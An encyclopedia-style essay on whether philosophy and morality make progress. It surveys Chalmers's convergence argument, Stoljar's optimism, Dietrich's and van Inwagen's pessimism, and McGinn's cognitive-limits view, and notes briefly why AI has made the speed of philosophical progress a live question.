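# Whether philosophy and moral inquiry make progress, and whether they can be sped up

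## What progress in philosophy and ethics could mean

Philosophy is the study of very general questions that observation and calculation do not settle on their own, such as whether the mind is anything more than the brain, whether people have free will, and what makes an act right or wrong. People have argued over some of these for more than two thousand years and still disagree, so philosophers dispute whether their subject makes progress, and if so, how much and of what kind. They also dispute whether morality makes progress in society at large, as well as in universities. Slavery was once lawful across much of the world and is now illegal everywhere. Almost everyone regards that as an improvement, but philosophers disagree about what makes it one, and about whether people learned something or merely changed their minds.

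The belief that human affairs improve over time became prominent in Europe in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress*, the French writers Turgot and Condorcet held that science and political freedom strengthen each other, and that advances in philosophy had made those in science possible. World wars and colonial conquest discredited much of this optimism in the twentieth century. In the last decade or so, philosophers have returned to the subject, mostly with the more modest claim that progress is possible, happens in particular places and domains, and can be reversed.

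### Three questions and a glass

David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, sorted the dispute about philosophy into three questions. In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014) he calls them the Existence Question (is there progress in philosophy?), the Comparison Question (is there as much as in science?) and the Explanation Question (why isn't there more?). The first two yield four positions, which Chalmers describes with the familiar image of the glass:

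| Position | Claim |
|---|---|
| Glass empty | Philosophy has made no progress |
| Glass half full | Philosophy has made some progress |
| Glass half empty | Philosophy has made less progress than science, or less than we would like |
| Glass full | Philosophy has made as much progress as science, or as much as we would like |

The two middle positions are compatible, and Chalmers expects almost anyone who does philosophy to accept both. He also thinks that people usually miss this when they debate progress. Pessimists argue that philosophy makes no progress, and optimists reply that it makes some, which doesn't address the complaint that it makes too little.

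Philosophers disagree widely about how much progress their field has made. In *Thinking about Progress*, Dellsén, Lawler and Norton put Eric Dietrich at one extreme, because he sees no progress at all, and Herman Cappelen at the other, because he holds that philosophy has answered all of its big questions, meaning those that philosophers of a given period consider central. Chalmers is a moderate pessimist, and Daniel Stoljar is a moderate optimist who thinks philosophy has made about as much progress as one could reasonably expect. Chalmers compares philosophy with mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, so a record that looks poor by his standard may still be respectable by Stoljar's.

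The comparison with science also assumes that the two subjects aim at the same kind of thing, or at least at comparable things. Norton (2023) defends this assumption in *Why philosophy needs a concept of progress*, but Helen Beebee rejects it. On her view, philosophers make progress by finding out which sets of opinions are coherent and survive examination, and asking which of the surviving sets is true brings no further progress. If she is right, it makes little sense to ask whether philosophy has progressed as much as chemistry.

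### What would count as progress

Chalmers measures progress by convergence to the truth. Convergence is a rise over time in the share of inquirers who accept the same answer to a question, and it is convergence to the truth when the answer is also correct. He chose this measure because he suspects that most philosophers go into the subject wanting to find out what is true, though he accepts that there are other kinds of progress. The main candidates are these, with examples mostly from Chalmers and from Dellsén and colleagues:

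| Measure | Example |
|---|---|
| True answers agreed on | Philosophers have moved a long way toward atheism, which is progress if there is no God |
| Problems solved | Stoljar argues that philosophers have solved Descartes's version of the mind–body problem, though not today's version |
| Errors eliminated | In 1963 Edmund Gettier gave counterexamples to the theory that knowledge is justified true belief |
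| Understanding gained | Models of degrees of belief help explain how confidence in "A and B" should depend on confidence in A and in B |
| New methods and distinctions | Saul Kripke separated what could not have been otherwise from what people can know without experience |
| Better conduct | Governments outlawed the slave trade |

A stopped clock illustrates Gettier's point. Suppose someone glances at it at exactly the time it shows. Their belief about the time is true and they have a good reason for it, yet most people hesitate to call it knowledge. Philosophers gave up the theory that knowledge is justified true belief because of cases like this, and they have not agreed on a replacement.

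If only fully true answers counted as progress, science would score badly, because many of its improvements replace one false theory with a better false theory. Bohr's model of the atom, for example, is strictly false but was an advance on the model before it. Some philosophers therefore measure progress by truthlikeness, which combines accuracy with informativeness. "The Earth is a sphere" is slightly false, but it is more truthlike than "the Earth is not flat", which is true but much less informative. By this standard, the theory that knowledge is justified true belief was progress over the cruder idea that knowledge is just true belief, even though Gettier refuted the justified-true-belief theory.

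Measuring progress by counting solved problems has a different odd consequence. In the best-known version, due to Thomas Kuhn and Larry Laudan, a research community decides what its problems are, so it can make progress by deciding that one no longer matters. Before Newton, physicists saw explaining how gravity could act across empty space as a serious problem, but Newton's successors stopped worrying about it. On this account, their loss of interest was progress, as was Einstein's later explanation. This is awkward for anyone who hopes to show that philosophy has solved its problems, because philosophers could also shorten their list by losing interest in some of them.

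In Daily Nous's *Progress & New Ideas in Philosophy*, Richard Pettigrew grants that philosophers establish few facts with certainty but argues that they are making substantial progress in understanding the issues. Alexander Bird sets a stricter standard for science. He holds that scientific progress is the growth of knowledge, so people who stumble on a true theory without good evidence have made no progress. Someone could apply the same standard to philosophy.

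It also matters whether an achievement is itself progress or only helps to bring it about. Dellsén and colleagues suggest that agreement may be neither, but only evidence that progress has occurred, much as a falling temperature is evidence that a patient is recovering. A new distinction may be valuable only for what it later allows people to find out.

### Philosophy, moral belief and moral practice

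The last row of the table, better conduct, is a different subject from the rest. People often confuse three kinds of progress: in academic philosophy, in moral belief (ordinary people forming better views about right and wrong) and in moral practice (people and institutions behaving better). Each can happen without the others. *The Idea of Moral Progress* (Moody-Adams 1999) distinguishes progress in moral belief from progress in moral practice.

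Gettier's counterexamples advanced academic philosophy but, as far as anyone can tell, did not improve anyone's morals. Moral beliefs can also change on their own, as they have about factory farming. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many people in Western societies now think that animals' interests count for something and find factory farming hard to justify, yet most of the population still eats what the farms produce. This change in belief happened without philosophers agreeing on a theory of why animals matter. Conduct can also improve without any change in moral beliefs or any new philosophy. If meat grown from cells became cheaper than meat from animals, shoppers might switch to save money, and factory farms would close.

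Moody-Adams thinks moral beliefs usually change before practices do. People deepen their grasp of a concept they already have, such as justice, and then lawmakers, teachers, judges and parents build the new understanding into institutions. Julia Hermann doubts this in *Moral progress in beliefs and practices*, published on Justice Everywhere. She argues that people find out what justice requires partly by drafting laws, trying policies and suffering injustice, and that some of the social changes that teach them this happen out of expediency or self-interest. In her view, belief and practice change each other, and only improvement in both counts as moral progress proper. That excludes someone who feels guilty about eating meat but keeps eating it, and a shopper who changes habits only to save money.

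Moral progress may include more than changes in practice. The Blog of the APA's *Vindicating Moral Progress* (2021) lists declines in absolute poverty, violence, famine and child mortality as possible signs of moral progress, but cautions that showing they are would take a lot more work. This caution seems right, because fewer children may die either because people care more about children or because someone invented a vaccine, and not everyone will call the second a moral improvement.

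Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell distinguish at least nine types of moral progress. These include better compliance with valid norms, better moral reasoning, better motivation and a better understanding of which beings have moral standing. They also include what Buchanan and Powell call proper demoralization, where people stop condemning something that was never wrong, as many have with homosexuality.

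### Whether there is a truth to converge on

This talk of better beliefs assumes that some moral beliefs are better than others, and moral realists have a straightforward account of how that could be. They take moral claims at face value. The claim that Nigel has an obligation to keep his promise, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), purports to report a fact, just as the claim that Nyx is a black cat does. Realists hold that some moral claims are true. The dispute about progress needs a fuller definition of realism, on which these claims are also true independently of what anyone thinks of them. A realist can still agree that cruelty is wrong because of the pain it causes, even though pain is in the mind, but denies that cruelty would become acceptable if everybody came to approve of it.

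Anti-realists deny that such independent moral facts exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* distinguishes three ways of doing so. Noncognitivists think someone who says "slavery is wrong" is expressing an attitude, not reporting a fact. Error theorists think the speaker is trying to report a fact but fails, because there are no moral facts. Non-objectivists think the claim can be true, but that the attitudes or conventions of some person or society make it true.

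This disagreement is a problem for Chalmers's measure, because a group cannot converge to the truth about a question that has no true answer. Chalmers acknowledges that his measure requires some realism about the subject. He cannot count agreement alone, since people can agree on a mistake, and a government can produce agreement by jailing dissenters. Theists, for example, regard the drift toward atheism as a step backward. Tallis makes the same point in *The ‘P’ Word* about physicalism, the view that the mind is wholly physical. Most philosophers hold this view, but he and Chalmers both think it is probably false.

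Error theorists cannot describe the spread of the belief that slavery is wrong as convergence to the truth, because on their theory the belief is false. Non-objectivists can, but they have to add that another society might converge on the opposite belief and be no less correct. Anti-realists who want to speak of moral progress generally need a different measure. Philip Kitcher treats morality as a kind of social technology that people developed to live together, and moral progress as solving the problems that arise when they fail to take account of one another's interests. He calls this "progress from" as opposed to "progress to", since on his account morality can improve without approaching a perfect form, just as ploughs did.

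Someone can be a realist about some questions and not others. Chalmers has some sympathy with anti-realism about ethics, but points out that plenty of other questions would still have true answers, including whether moral realism is correct.

### Why speed became a question

For most of philosophy's history, hardly anyone had reason to care how fast it progressed, since a solution to a problem like free will would be as welcome in three hundred years as it is today. Some writers on AI now think that some philosophical questions need answers soon. They argue that AI may speed up science and technology much more than it speeds up philosophy, and that the new technology may then force people to make large decisions, some of them irreversible, that depend on unsettled philosophical questions. Others reply that these questions can be answered later.

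One such question is which beings have moral status, meaning that their interests count for their own sake. A company that can run a million copies of an AI system would like to know whether switching them off wrongs anyone. Another question is how to weigh future people, including whether someone born in a thousand years counts as much as someone alive now, and whether adding happy people to the world is good at all. A policy that makes living people slightly poorer and human extinction slightly less likely can look good or bad depending on the answer.

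A third question is how to act on tiny probabilities. The standard rule is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option, and choose the option with the highest total. Suppose one option saves a thousand lives for certain, and the other has a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving ten quadrillion. The second has an expected value of ten thousand lives, so it is the better choice under the rule, though it will almost certainly save nobody. Many people find that hard to accept, but the rules that avoid it tend to have strange results of their own.

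Speeding up inquiry into questions like these means making more progress per year or per decade, which requires a way to measure progress. One measure is how many philosophers hold true beliefs. Chalmers guesses that, on optimistic assumptions, perhaps 10–20% more philosophers had true beliefs about the big questions of 1809 in 2009 than in 1809. If that means percentage points, the rate is between half a point and one point a decade. At that rate, moving from an even split to 90% agreement on the right answer would take between 400 and 800 years. Chalmers's figure is a guess, and the arithmetic only shows what a rate of convergence would look like. Another measure is how many errors philosophers eliminate, and by that measure there can be progress without convergence. Gettier refuted a theory of knowledge with a few examples, though philosophers still do not agree on what knowledge is.

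Anyone who wants to fund faster philosophy has to choose among these measures, if only implicitly. Dellsén, Firing and colleagues argue in *What Is Philosophical Progress?* that without an account of progress, nobody can say which of two research projects is likely to yield more of it. Saying that progress comes in many forms does not help much, because it gives no way to compare a project that invents a method with one that applies a theory. They propose that philosophers make progress when they put people in a position to better understand how things depend on one another, usually by making new arguments, theories or distinctions public. A funder who doubled the supply of illuminating published arguments but left opinion as divided as before would have sped philosophy up by their measure but not by Chalmers's.

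## The case that philosophy rarely settles its questions

Physicists disagree at the frontier of their field, but they no longer argue about a large body of established theory. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen thinks philosophy has no such settled body of theory. In 2004 he wrote that the cutting edge of philosophy is "pretty much the whole of it". Chalmers starts from this complaint in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* and makes it more precise. His thesis is that philosophers as a group have not achieved large convergence to the truth on their big questions.

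### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers counts a question as big if philosophers regarded it as big at the start of the period he examines. Today's big questions would be a poor test, since a question usually counts as big partly because people disagree about it. He calls convergence large if it matches what scientists and mathematicians have reached on their own big questions over the same period.

He also needs a way to measure agreement, and suggests adapting a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

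α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Here Dₒ is how often pairs of respondents actually disagree, and Dₑ is how often they would disagree by chance. In a simplified case with one yes-or-no question, chance means that everyone tosses a coin, so pairs disagree half the time. If philosophers split evenly, real pairs also disagree half the time, and alpha is 0. If they split 60–40, pairs disagree 48% of the time, and alpha is only 0.04. A 90–10 split gives 0.64, and unanimity gives 1. Small majorities therefore barely raise alpha, and Chalmers suggests that it may be useful to square the result, which would reduce their effect further.

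His argument has two premises:

1. Empirical premise: philosophers have not reached large convergence on their big questions.
2. Bridging premise: if they have not reached large convergence on these questions, they have not reached large convergence to the truth on them.

The thesis follows. The bridging premise needs a further assumption, because "large" means "as much as in the sciences". If it meant some fixed amount, the premise would be trivially true, since people who haven't converged can't have converged on the truth. But on the relative meaning, philosophers could converge less than scientists and still converge more to the truth. Suppose agreement among scientists rose by 50 percentage points, of which 45 went to false answers, while agreement among philosophers rose by 10 points, all on true answers. To rule this out, Chalmers assumes that when scientists converge, they are at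 least as likely to be right as philosophers are when they converge.

Someone could object that most scientific theories eventually turn out false. Chalmers answers that this matters less if the questions are coarse enough. For example, physicists have replaced several models of the atom but still agree that matter is made of atoms.

The argument depends mainly on its empirical premise, which Chalmers admits nobody can settle without data. Ideally, he would compare surveys of philosophers from 1809 and 1909 with matching surveys of physicists and chemists, but none exist. He does have a survey of philosophers from 2009, in which only one answer to any of thirty questions had more than 80% support. That shows how divided philosophers were in 2009, but a field can still be divided after its members have moved much closer to agreement. Scientists may also have started out closer to agreement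 than philosophers did, and so had less disagreement to resolve. Chalmers grants this possibility but finds it implausible, because scientists also disagreed about their big questions at the start and have since come close to unanimity on many of them.

### Hilbert's problems and Russell's

Chalmers gets some historical evidence from two famous lists. In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert posed 23 problems. By Chalmers's count, mathematicians have clearly solved about ten and partly solved another seven. In 1912 Bertrand Russell published *The Problems of Philosophy*, which discusses questions such as whether matter exists and whether past experience justifies expectations about the future. Philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of Russell's problems and have come close on almost none.

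This comparison is less fair than it looks. Hilbert was choosing problems for mathematicians to work on, and he wanted them to be hard but within reach. Russell was introducing beginners to questions that had mostly been open for centuries, and he ended his book by conceding that philosophers can seldom know definite answers to them. Problems chosen in the hope of a solution should be solved more often over a century than questions that no one had managed to answer.

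Hilbert's problems are also mostly narrower than the philosophical ones. He did not ask what numbers are, which philosophers of mathematics still argue about. Philosophers would do better on a list of similarly narrow questions, such as whether every justified true belief is knowledge. Mathematics is also the most favourable science to pick, because a proof leaves little to dispute. Chalmers expects a similar pattern in physics, chemistry and biology, but he gives no count for them.

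Even so, the way the two men chose their problems probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because it is hard to name several broad questions that philosophers thought central in 1912 and have since answered to nearly everyone's satisfaction. The lists are decent evidence that philosophers have not settled what they cared about most, but weak evidence about how far philosophy trails mathematics.

### Why arguments don't force agreement

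Mathematicians argue from axioms, and scientists from observations, that almost everyone in their field accepts. In philosophy, opponents of an argument can usually reject a premise without serious drawbacks, which Chalmers calls premise deniability. He calls an argument decisive if the community regards all its premises and inferences as undeniable, or as deniable only with enormous drawbacks. He thinks decisive arguments for strong conclusions are common in science and rare in philosophy.

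The zombie argument, which Chalmers himself made famous, is a good example. It is an argument against physicalism about the mind. In this debate a zombie is an atom-for-atom duplicate of a person that behaves exactly like that person but has no conscious experience. A simple version goes like this:

1. Zombies are conceivable, meaning that people can think of them without contradiction.
2. If zombies are conceivable, they are possible.
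3. If zombies are possible, consciousness is something over and above the physical facts.
4. So physicalism is false.

Some physicalists deny that zombies are conceivable. They hold that anyone who thought through everything a brain does when a person is in pain, including the wincing, the complaining and the remembering, would find nothing else that a zombie could lack. The difficulty for this view is that most people feel sure there is something else.

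Other physicalists accept that zombies are conceivable but deny that they are possible. They use water as an analogy. Before people knew any chemistry, they could conceive of water that wasn't H₂O, but water is H₂O and, according to Saul Kripke, could not have been anything else. These physicalists have to accept that brain states necessarily come with experiences, even though nobody could work this out just by thinking about brains.

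Dualists, who think consciousness is not physical, reply that the comparison fails. Someone who seems to imagine water without H₂O is really imagining another liquid that looks and tastes like water. That explanation doesn't work for pain, because anything that feels like pain is pain. Many physicalists then revise their view and say that zombies are impossible but seem possible because of the special concepts people use to think about their own experiences. Dualists ask whether a zombie would have those concepts too, and the argument continues.

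Dualists face a difficulty too. Physicists have good evidence that physical events can be fully explained by physical causes. If so, and if pain makes people pull their hands off hot stoves, it seems that pain must be physical. A dualist can answer that physics is incomplete, or that a brain state causes both the pain and the movement while the pain itself causes nothing. Both answers are uncomfortable, but neither is absurd enough to make dualists abandon their view.

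In the 2009 survey, 36% of philosophers called zombies conceivable but impossible, 23% called them possible, and 16% called them inconceivable. Each camp now understands its commitments much better than before the zombie argument appeared. Chalmers calls this "sophisticated disagreement". Philosophers replace crude versions of a view with better ones, but they rarely abandon the general view.

Scientists can also protect a theory by adjusting their background assumptions. Chalmers replies that other scientists usually find the repaired theory untenable, while philosophers usually find the repaired view respectable. Adding more arguments doesn't help much, because someone who can reject each argument without giving up much can usually reject all of them without giving up much.

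A philosophical argument can have value even if people can deny its premises. A premise can be true, and some people may know it, even though others deny it. An argument may also persuade people who have no view yet. Chalmers's claim is about what changes a profession's views, and he seems to be right about that.

### What might explain the lack of agreement

Premise deniability describes the problem more than it explains it, because it leaves open why philosophers lack premises strong enough to settle their big questions. The most popular explanation is disciplinary speciation, in which a field splits off from philosophy as a new science once it has a method that settles its questions. That can't be the full explanation, because psychology split off without settling how mind and body are related. Chalmers considers six other explanations and thinks all of them may be partly right.

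One possible explanation for philosophers' failure to agree is anti-realism, here the view that there is no objective truth for them to find. Even if that is so in ethics, it does not explain why philosophers also disagree about whether moral realism is correct. Anti-realism could explain every such disagreement only if it applied to all of philosophy, a view few philosophers find attractive.

Philosophers may also disagree because they use the same word in different senses. One may call an action free if nobody forced the person to do it. Another may call it free only if the person could have done otherwise with exactly the same past. Once they notice this, part of their dispute disappears, but they may still disagree about whether anyone deserves blame, which isn't a question about the word "free". Chalmers thinks verbal disputes are common, but he doubts that they account for disagreement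 about the mind–body problem or about basic questions of what people ought to do.

Another explanation, that philosophical claims are far from any data, has difficulties. Many claims about the distant past or very small particles are also far from data, and mathematicians do without observations altogether. If mathematicians can use axioms and intuitions as their data, it is unclear why philosophers can't. Social scientists are closer to data than philosophers are, but they still agree much less than physicists do.

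Social factors clearly affect which views are popular. W. V. Quine attacked the distinction between sentences that are true by meaning and sentences that are true because of how the world is, and the distinction was unpopular for decades afterwards. Chalmers thinks Quine's influence in the profession was part of the reason. Prior commitment seems to matter too. Chalmers suspects that he and Andy Clark won over more people with their arguments that a mind can extend beyond the body than he did with his arguments against physicalism, because fewer people had already taken a side. But scientists also have powerful professors and pet theories, and it's hard to believe that philosophers would have solved the mind–body problem by now if they had been given the funding and incentives of the human genome project.

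The last two explanations are about human brains. One is that people may have some psychological flaw that keeps them from recognising philosophical truths. If ideal reasoners would agree, then something must be wrong with how actual philosophers reason, but that doesn't identify the flaw or explain why it impairs philosophy so much more than physics. The other is that evolution may never have selected for philosophical ability because it didn't help our ancestors survive. Abstract mathematics presumably didn't help them survive either, and people turned out to be quite good at it.

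Chalmers compares the problem to a lock and key. A full explanation would have to show what is distinctive about philosophical questions and why human minds or institutions are a bad fit for them. He thinks nobody has done this yet.

### No progress at all

Eric Dietrich (2011), in *There Is No Progress in Philosophy*, goes much further and holds that philosophy has not advanced at all. He imagines Aristotle visiting a modern university. In a physics lecture, Aristotle learns that a feather and an iron ball fall at the same rate in a vacuum, and soon faints from shock. Then, in a metaphysics class, he follows everything and raises his hand to correct the professor. Dietrich also observes that physicists learn relativity without reading Einstein's papers, while philosophers still pore over Frege and Wittgenstein. He thinks this is because physicists regard Einstein's theories as true, whereas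 philosophers regard Frege's and Wittgenstein's only as interesting and important.

According to Dietrich, scientists rarely convince their opponents but do convince the next generation, whereas each new generation of philosophers divides along much the same lines as the last. He doesn't claim that scientists are more open-minded, and notes that Einstein apparently died believing that quantum mechanics was wrong. Even refutations in philosophy may not last. In 1970 Kripke persuaded many philosophers that if water is H₂O, it could not have been anything else. In 1975 Allan Gibbard defended the older idea that some identities could have been otherwise, and according to Dietrich both positions still have defenders today.

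The Aristotle story depends a good deal on which classes he attends, since he would be lost in a logic class. Dietrich acknowledges that metaphysicians now use logics Aristotle couldn't have imagined, but he calls this staying current, not progress. When critics bring up new concepts, he asks for true theories and widespread agreement about them. So he measures progress roughly as Chalmers does, and his evidence supports roughly the same conclusion. It supports "no progress whatsoever" only if new tools and better understanding don't count as progress, and Dietrich does little to show that they don't.

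Dietrich's explanation for the lack of progress builds on Thomas Nagel's. Nagel holds that we can't avoid seeing ourselves both from the inside and from the outside. From the inside we seem to choose freely, while from the outside we look like physical objects that obey causal laws, and neither view cancels the other. Dietrich extends this to every philosophical problem, arguing that each is a clash between points of view from which contradictory answers look equally good. He concedes that his explanation is itself philosophy, so it will convince hardly anyone.

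Van Inwagen thinks that no philosophical argument for a substantive conclusion succeeds, though he doesn't say that philosophers have achieved nothing. As David Alexander quotes him, an argument succeeds only if it could, under ideal circumstances, convert an audience of "ideal agnostics", who reason ideally and start with no view on the question, while an equally ideal opponent argues back. According to *Are There any Successful Philosophical Arguments?* (2017), he first defends this criterion and then infers from the way philosophers actually disagree that no argument for a substantive philosophical conclusion meets it.

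Van Inwagen's own debate with David Lewis about free will shows why he finds the inference natural. Van Inwagen argues that people cannot have free will if the past and the laws of nature fix everything they do. He called Lewis's reply the finest essay ever written in defence of the opposing view, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Thinking about Free Will*, but still rejected its conclusion. In *Quam dilecta* he asks how philosophers can be justified in believing anything significant when equally intelligent people who know all the same arguments disagree with them.

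But neither van Inwagen nor Lewis was an ideal reasoner, or an agnostic. Chalmers objects that people fall so far short of ideal that their disagreements reveal little about what ideal agnostics would conclude. This seems right, and it leaves van Inwagen's claim possible but unsupported. Fischer and Tognazzini (2007) also argue, in *Exploring Evil and Philosophical Failure*, that his criterion is too strict. Alexander adds that if van Inwagen were right, anyone who started out agnostic about a philosophical thesis should stay agnostic forever. Van Inwagen's claim also looks like a substantive philosophical thesis, in which case no argument for it could succeed by his own criterion.

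### Whether the answers lie beyond human minds

Colin McGinn (1993), in *Problems in philosophy*, argues that philosophical questions have answers but that humans can't reach them. He starts from the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, and mysteries, which they aren't. A chimpanzee will never combine general relativity with quantum mechanics because its mind isn't equipped to do so. McGinn thinks humans are limited in the same way when they try to understand consciousness, the self, meaning and free will. In his view, these questions are hard for us because of how our minds work, and not because they are objectively difficult.

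In Dietrich's summary, McGinn thinks people understand things best when they can break them into simple elements and see how those combine. This works for chemistry, where the behaviour of molecules explains why water is liquid. It doesn't seem to work for consciousness, since nobody can see how any arrangement of neurons adds up to the feeling of pain.

McGinn may be right about how people prefer to think, but a preference doesn't establish a permanent limit on what they can understand. Diana Pérez argues that his case is inconclusive, especially the part that rests on dividing the mind into special-purpose modules. The long record of failure is also weak evidence for such a limit, because the record would look the same if the questions were solvable but very hard.

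Van Inwagen (2009), in *Metaphysics*, gives a simpler argument for a similar conclusion. He pretends that IQ measures the abilities that matter in metaphysics. A species with an average IQ of 60 plainly couldn't solve metaphysical problems, and one with an average of 160 would have a better chance than we do. Humans average 100, so we can solve them only if the required average is 100 or lower. Van Inwagen asks why it should be 90 or 95 when it could just as well be 130, 170 or 250.

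Some invented probabilities illustrate the argument. Suppose the cut-off is equally likely to be anywhere from 60 to 250. It probably isn't below 90, because humans would then have made more progress. That leaves the 10 points from 90 to 100, where humans could just manage metaphysics, and the 150 points from 100 to 250, where they couldn't. The chance that humans can do metaphysics is then 10 in 160, or about 6%.

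Chalmers rejects the assumption that it would be a fluke for humans to be just barely smart enough. He points out that we already seem to be just barely smart enough to answer a vast range of questions in science and mathematics, which would be a strange coincidence if the cut-offs were scattered evenly. Perhaps any species above a certain threshold of intelligence can eventually answer a very wide range of questions, and humans are slightly above it. Someone who thinks the cut-off is as likely to be between 90 and 100 as anywhere above 100 gets even odds that humans are smart enough, instead of 6%. Van Inwagen could reply that people mostly notice the scientific questions they can make progress on, so the coincidence may be smaller than it looks. Chalmers concludes only that the matter is open, and the evidence doesn't seem to support much more than that.

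### What each diagnosis means for speed

If the big questions are merely hard, more effort should help, but producing more arguments may not, since opponents can deny the new premises too. Chalmers thinks philosophers may need new methods, new insights and perhaps conceptual revolutions. Where a dispute is verbal, progress could take far less work, because it requires clarifying what people mean rather than discovering a deep truth. If professional habits are part of the problem, universities could change what they reward.

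If van Inwagen is right about human intelligence, hiring more philosophers will not settle the big questions, though increasing their intelligence might. Chalmers mentions that people could enhance their own minds, or build artificial beings more intelligent than themselves, which could then build still more intelligent ones. As Dietrich reads him, McGinn is less encouraging. An alien might find the answers easily, but we would understand its explanation about as well as a dog understands how a factory makes dog toys, so we would have to take the answers on trust.

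If some questions have no answers, no amount of effort or intelligence will lead people to converge on the truth about them. Inquiry could at most show that they have no answers, so that people could stop looking. If Nagel's diagnosis and Dietrich's extension of it are right, smarter minds would not help either, because any intelligent being that took up philosophy would run into the same clash of viewpoints.

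Nobody knows which diagnosis is correct, and different questions may call for different ones. Chalmers recommends that philosophers work on the assumption that the questions are answerable but unsolved, since otherwise they will never find out how far philosophy can take them. That is a good reason to keep doing philosophy, but a weaker reason to spend much more on doing it faster, because a funder also has to consider how likely the assumption is to be true and what else the money could buy.

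## The case that philosophy does solve problems

In *Philosophical Progress* (2017), Daniel Stoljar defends what he calls reasonable optimism, the view that philosophers have solved reasonably many of their big problems and can expect to solve reasonably many more. He doesn't claim that they have solved all of them or ever will. Philosophers still argue about mind and body, as René Descartes did in the 1640s, and pessimists take it as a sign that nobody has got very far, but Stoljar thinks they are confusing a topic with a problem.

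### Topics and problems

Stoljar sorts philosophical questions into three levels. The broadest are topics, such as the relation between mind and body, which last for centuries. Each topic includes big questions that depend on what people believe at the time, and each big question includes small questions about particular arguments. In 1982, for example, Frank Jackson argued that someone could know all the physical facts and still not know certain facts about sensation, and some critics said that he had made an elementary logical mistake. Philosophers of mind now agree that he hadn't. Pessimists can accept that philosophers settle small questions like this one, so the dispute is about the big questions.

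Stoljar thinks that most pessimism rests on an argument like this:

1. The big questions that philosophers debate today are the same ones they debated centuries ago.
2. Today's big questions are unsolved.
3. So the old big questions are unsolved too.

The conclusion follows, because a single question can't be both solved and unsolved. Stoljar rejects the first premise. He adds in *Philosophy* (Oxford University Press, 2018) that people in every field disagree about the questions they are currently working on, so present disagreement doesn't count against philosophy in particular.

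He still has to show that philosophers solved the old questions. His main example, as Stoljar sets it out in *Is there Progress in Philosophy?*, is Descartes's version of the mind–body problem. Descartes thought that matter is nothing but extension, meaning that to be a physical thing is just to take up space. His problem then consists of three claims that can't all be true:

1. Every truth is a truth about extension, or depends entirely on truths about extension.
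2. Truths about thought are not about extension and don't depend on it.
3. There are truths about thought.

Descartes gave up the first claim and concluded that thought is not material. This required him to assume that he understood matter well enough to know that it couldn't produce thought. Geometry gave him a clear idea of extension, so the assumption was plausible if matter is extension. Antoine Arnauld objected that mind or matter might have relevant features that Descartes didn't know about. Descartes in effect replied that there were none.

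After Descartes's death, scientists and philosophers came to think that matter fills space, so geometry doesn't fully describe its nature. If they are right, the first claim is false even for stones. Descartes may have been right that thought doesn't depend on extension, but it could still depend on matter. This removes his reason for thinking that the mind isn't physical, though it doesn't prove that the mind is physical. Stoljar counts removing that reason as the solution to Descartes's problem.

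A successor to this problem looks like the same question. It replaces "extension" with "the facts of physics, chemistry and biology" and "thought" with "what experiences feel like", and the three claims conflict again. This is roughly the problem behind the zombie argument. Stoljar says it is a new problem, because only Descartes's version depends on identifying matter with extension. Pointing out that matter is more than extension would not answer the zombie argument.

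Stoljar calls these boundary problems. One claim sets a limit on what can be true, known or reasonable, and the other two imply that something lies beyond the limit. He thinks philosophers often solve such problems by giving up the limit, and offers three more examples:

| Old problem | Claim philosophers gave up | What they can ask instead |
|---|---|---|
| David Hume: how can it be reasonable to expect the future to be like the past? | Beliefs about the world are reasonable only if they come from perception or follow logically from beliefs that do | Why evidence supports some predictions and not others |
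| W. V. Quine: how can words have meanings, if behaviour must determine meaning but doesn't? | Behaviour must determine meaning | How meaning fits into the natural world |
| How can historical events have causes, if causes require strict laws and history has none? | Causes require strict laws in the way this problem assumes | What kind of things historical entities are |

### Whether the solutions change the subject

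Slezak, in *Is there progress in philosophy?*, objects that Stoljar distinguishes problems too finely. Descartes wanted to know how to reconcile the mind with the physical facts, and philosophers today still do, though their idea of the physical facts has changed. The Roman poet Lucretius also had a different idea of atoms, but the puzzle of how atoms could add up to a mind was the same. Slezak compares Stoljar's approach to looking at people's noses and freckles and missing how much people have in common.

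Stoljar replies that an answer can be progress even if it leads to another question. Suppose a historian shows that the First World War caused the Second. People will then ask what caused the First, but the historian has still found something out. Physics has similar cases. Nineteenth-century physicists tried to measure how fast the Earth moves through the ether, a substance they thought carried light. Einstein's theory of relativity made the ether unnecessary, and hardly anyone would call that changing the subject, even though physicists went on asking about light.

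Slezak seems right that a wider puzzle lay behind Descartes's argument and is still unsolved. But Stoljar is right that a famous argument failed and that philosophers know why. How much progress this is depends on how narrowly one words the questions. Chalmers words scientific questions broadly when he defends the record of science. Broad wording makes philosophy look worse, because the question "is the mind physical?" stays open while narrower versions of it replace one another.

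Chalmers also tests questions that were big at the start of a period, so Stoljar's claim about old questions challenges him directly. Keren, in *Disagreement, Progress, and the Goal of Philosophy*, quotes Stoljar as finding "considerable convergence on how to answer the earlier big questions", but doubts that optimists should put much hope in this reply. Stoljar supports the claim with a handful of cases, not a count of solved and unsolved problems. "Reasonably many" is also so vague that it's hard to say what track record would refute the claim.

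Defining problems narrowly can also make them too easy to solve. If every refuted argument counts as a solved problem, philosophers can solve as many as they like by making bad arguments and then refuting them. Stoljar can answer that a problem counts only if it was big at the time and its premises were plausible. Descartes's problem clearly passes this test. The one about causes in history is a weaker example, since it mattered mostly to specialists.

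Hume's problem is also a weaker example because part of his original case is still disputed. Hume also argued that anyone who defends prediction by pointing to its past success is already assuming that the future will be like the past, and dropping the demand for logical proof doesn't answer this. Stoljar could reply that nobody can defend logic without using logic either, so it is unreasonable to ask for a non-circular defence of prediction. That may be correct, but philosophers still argue about it.

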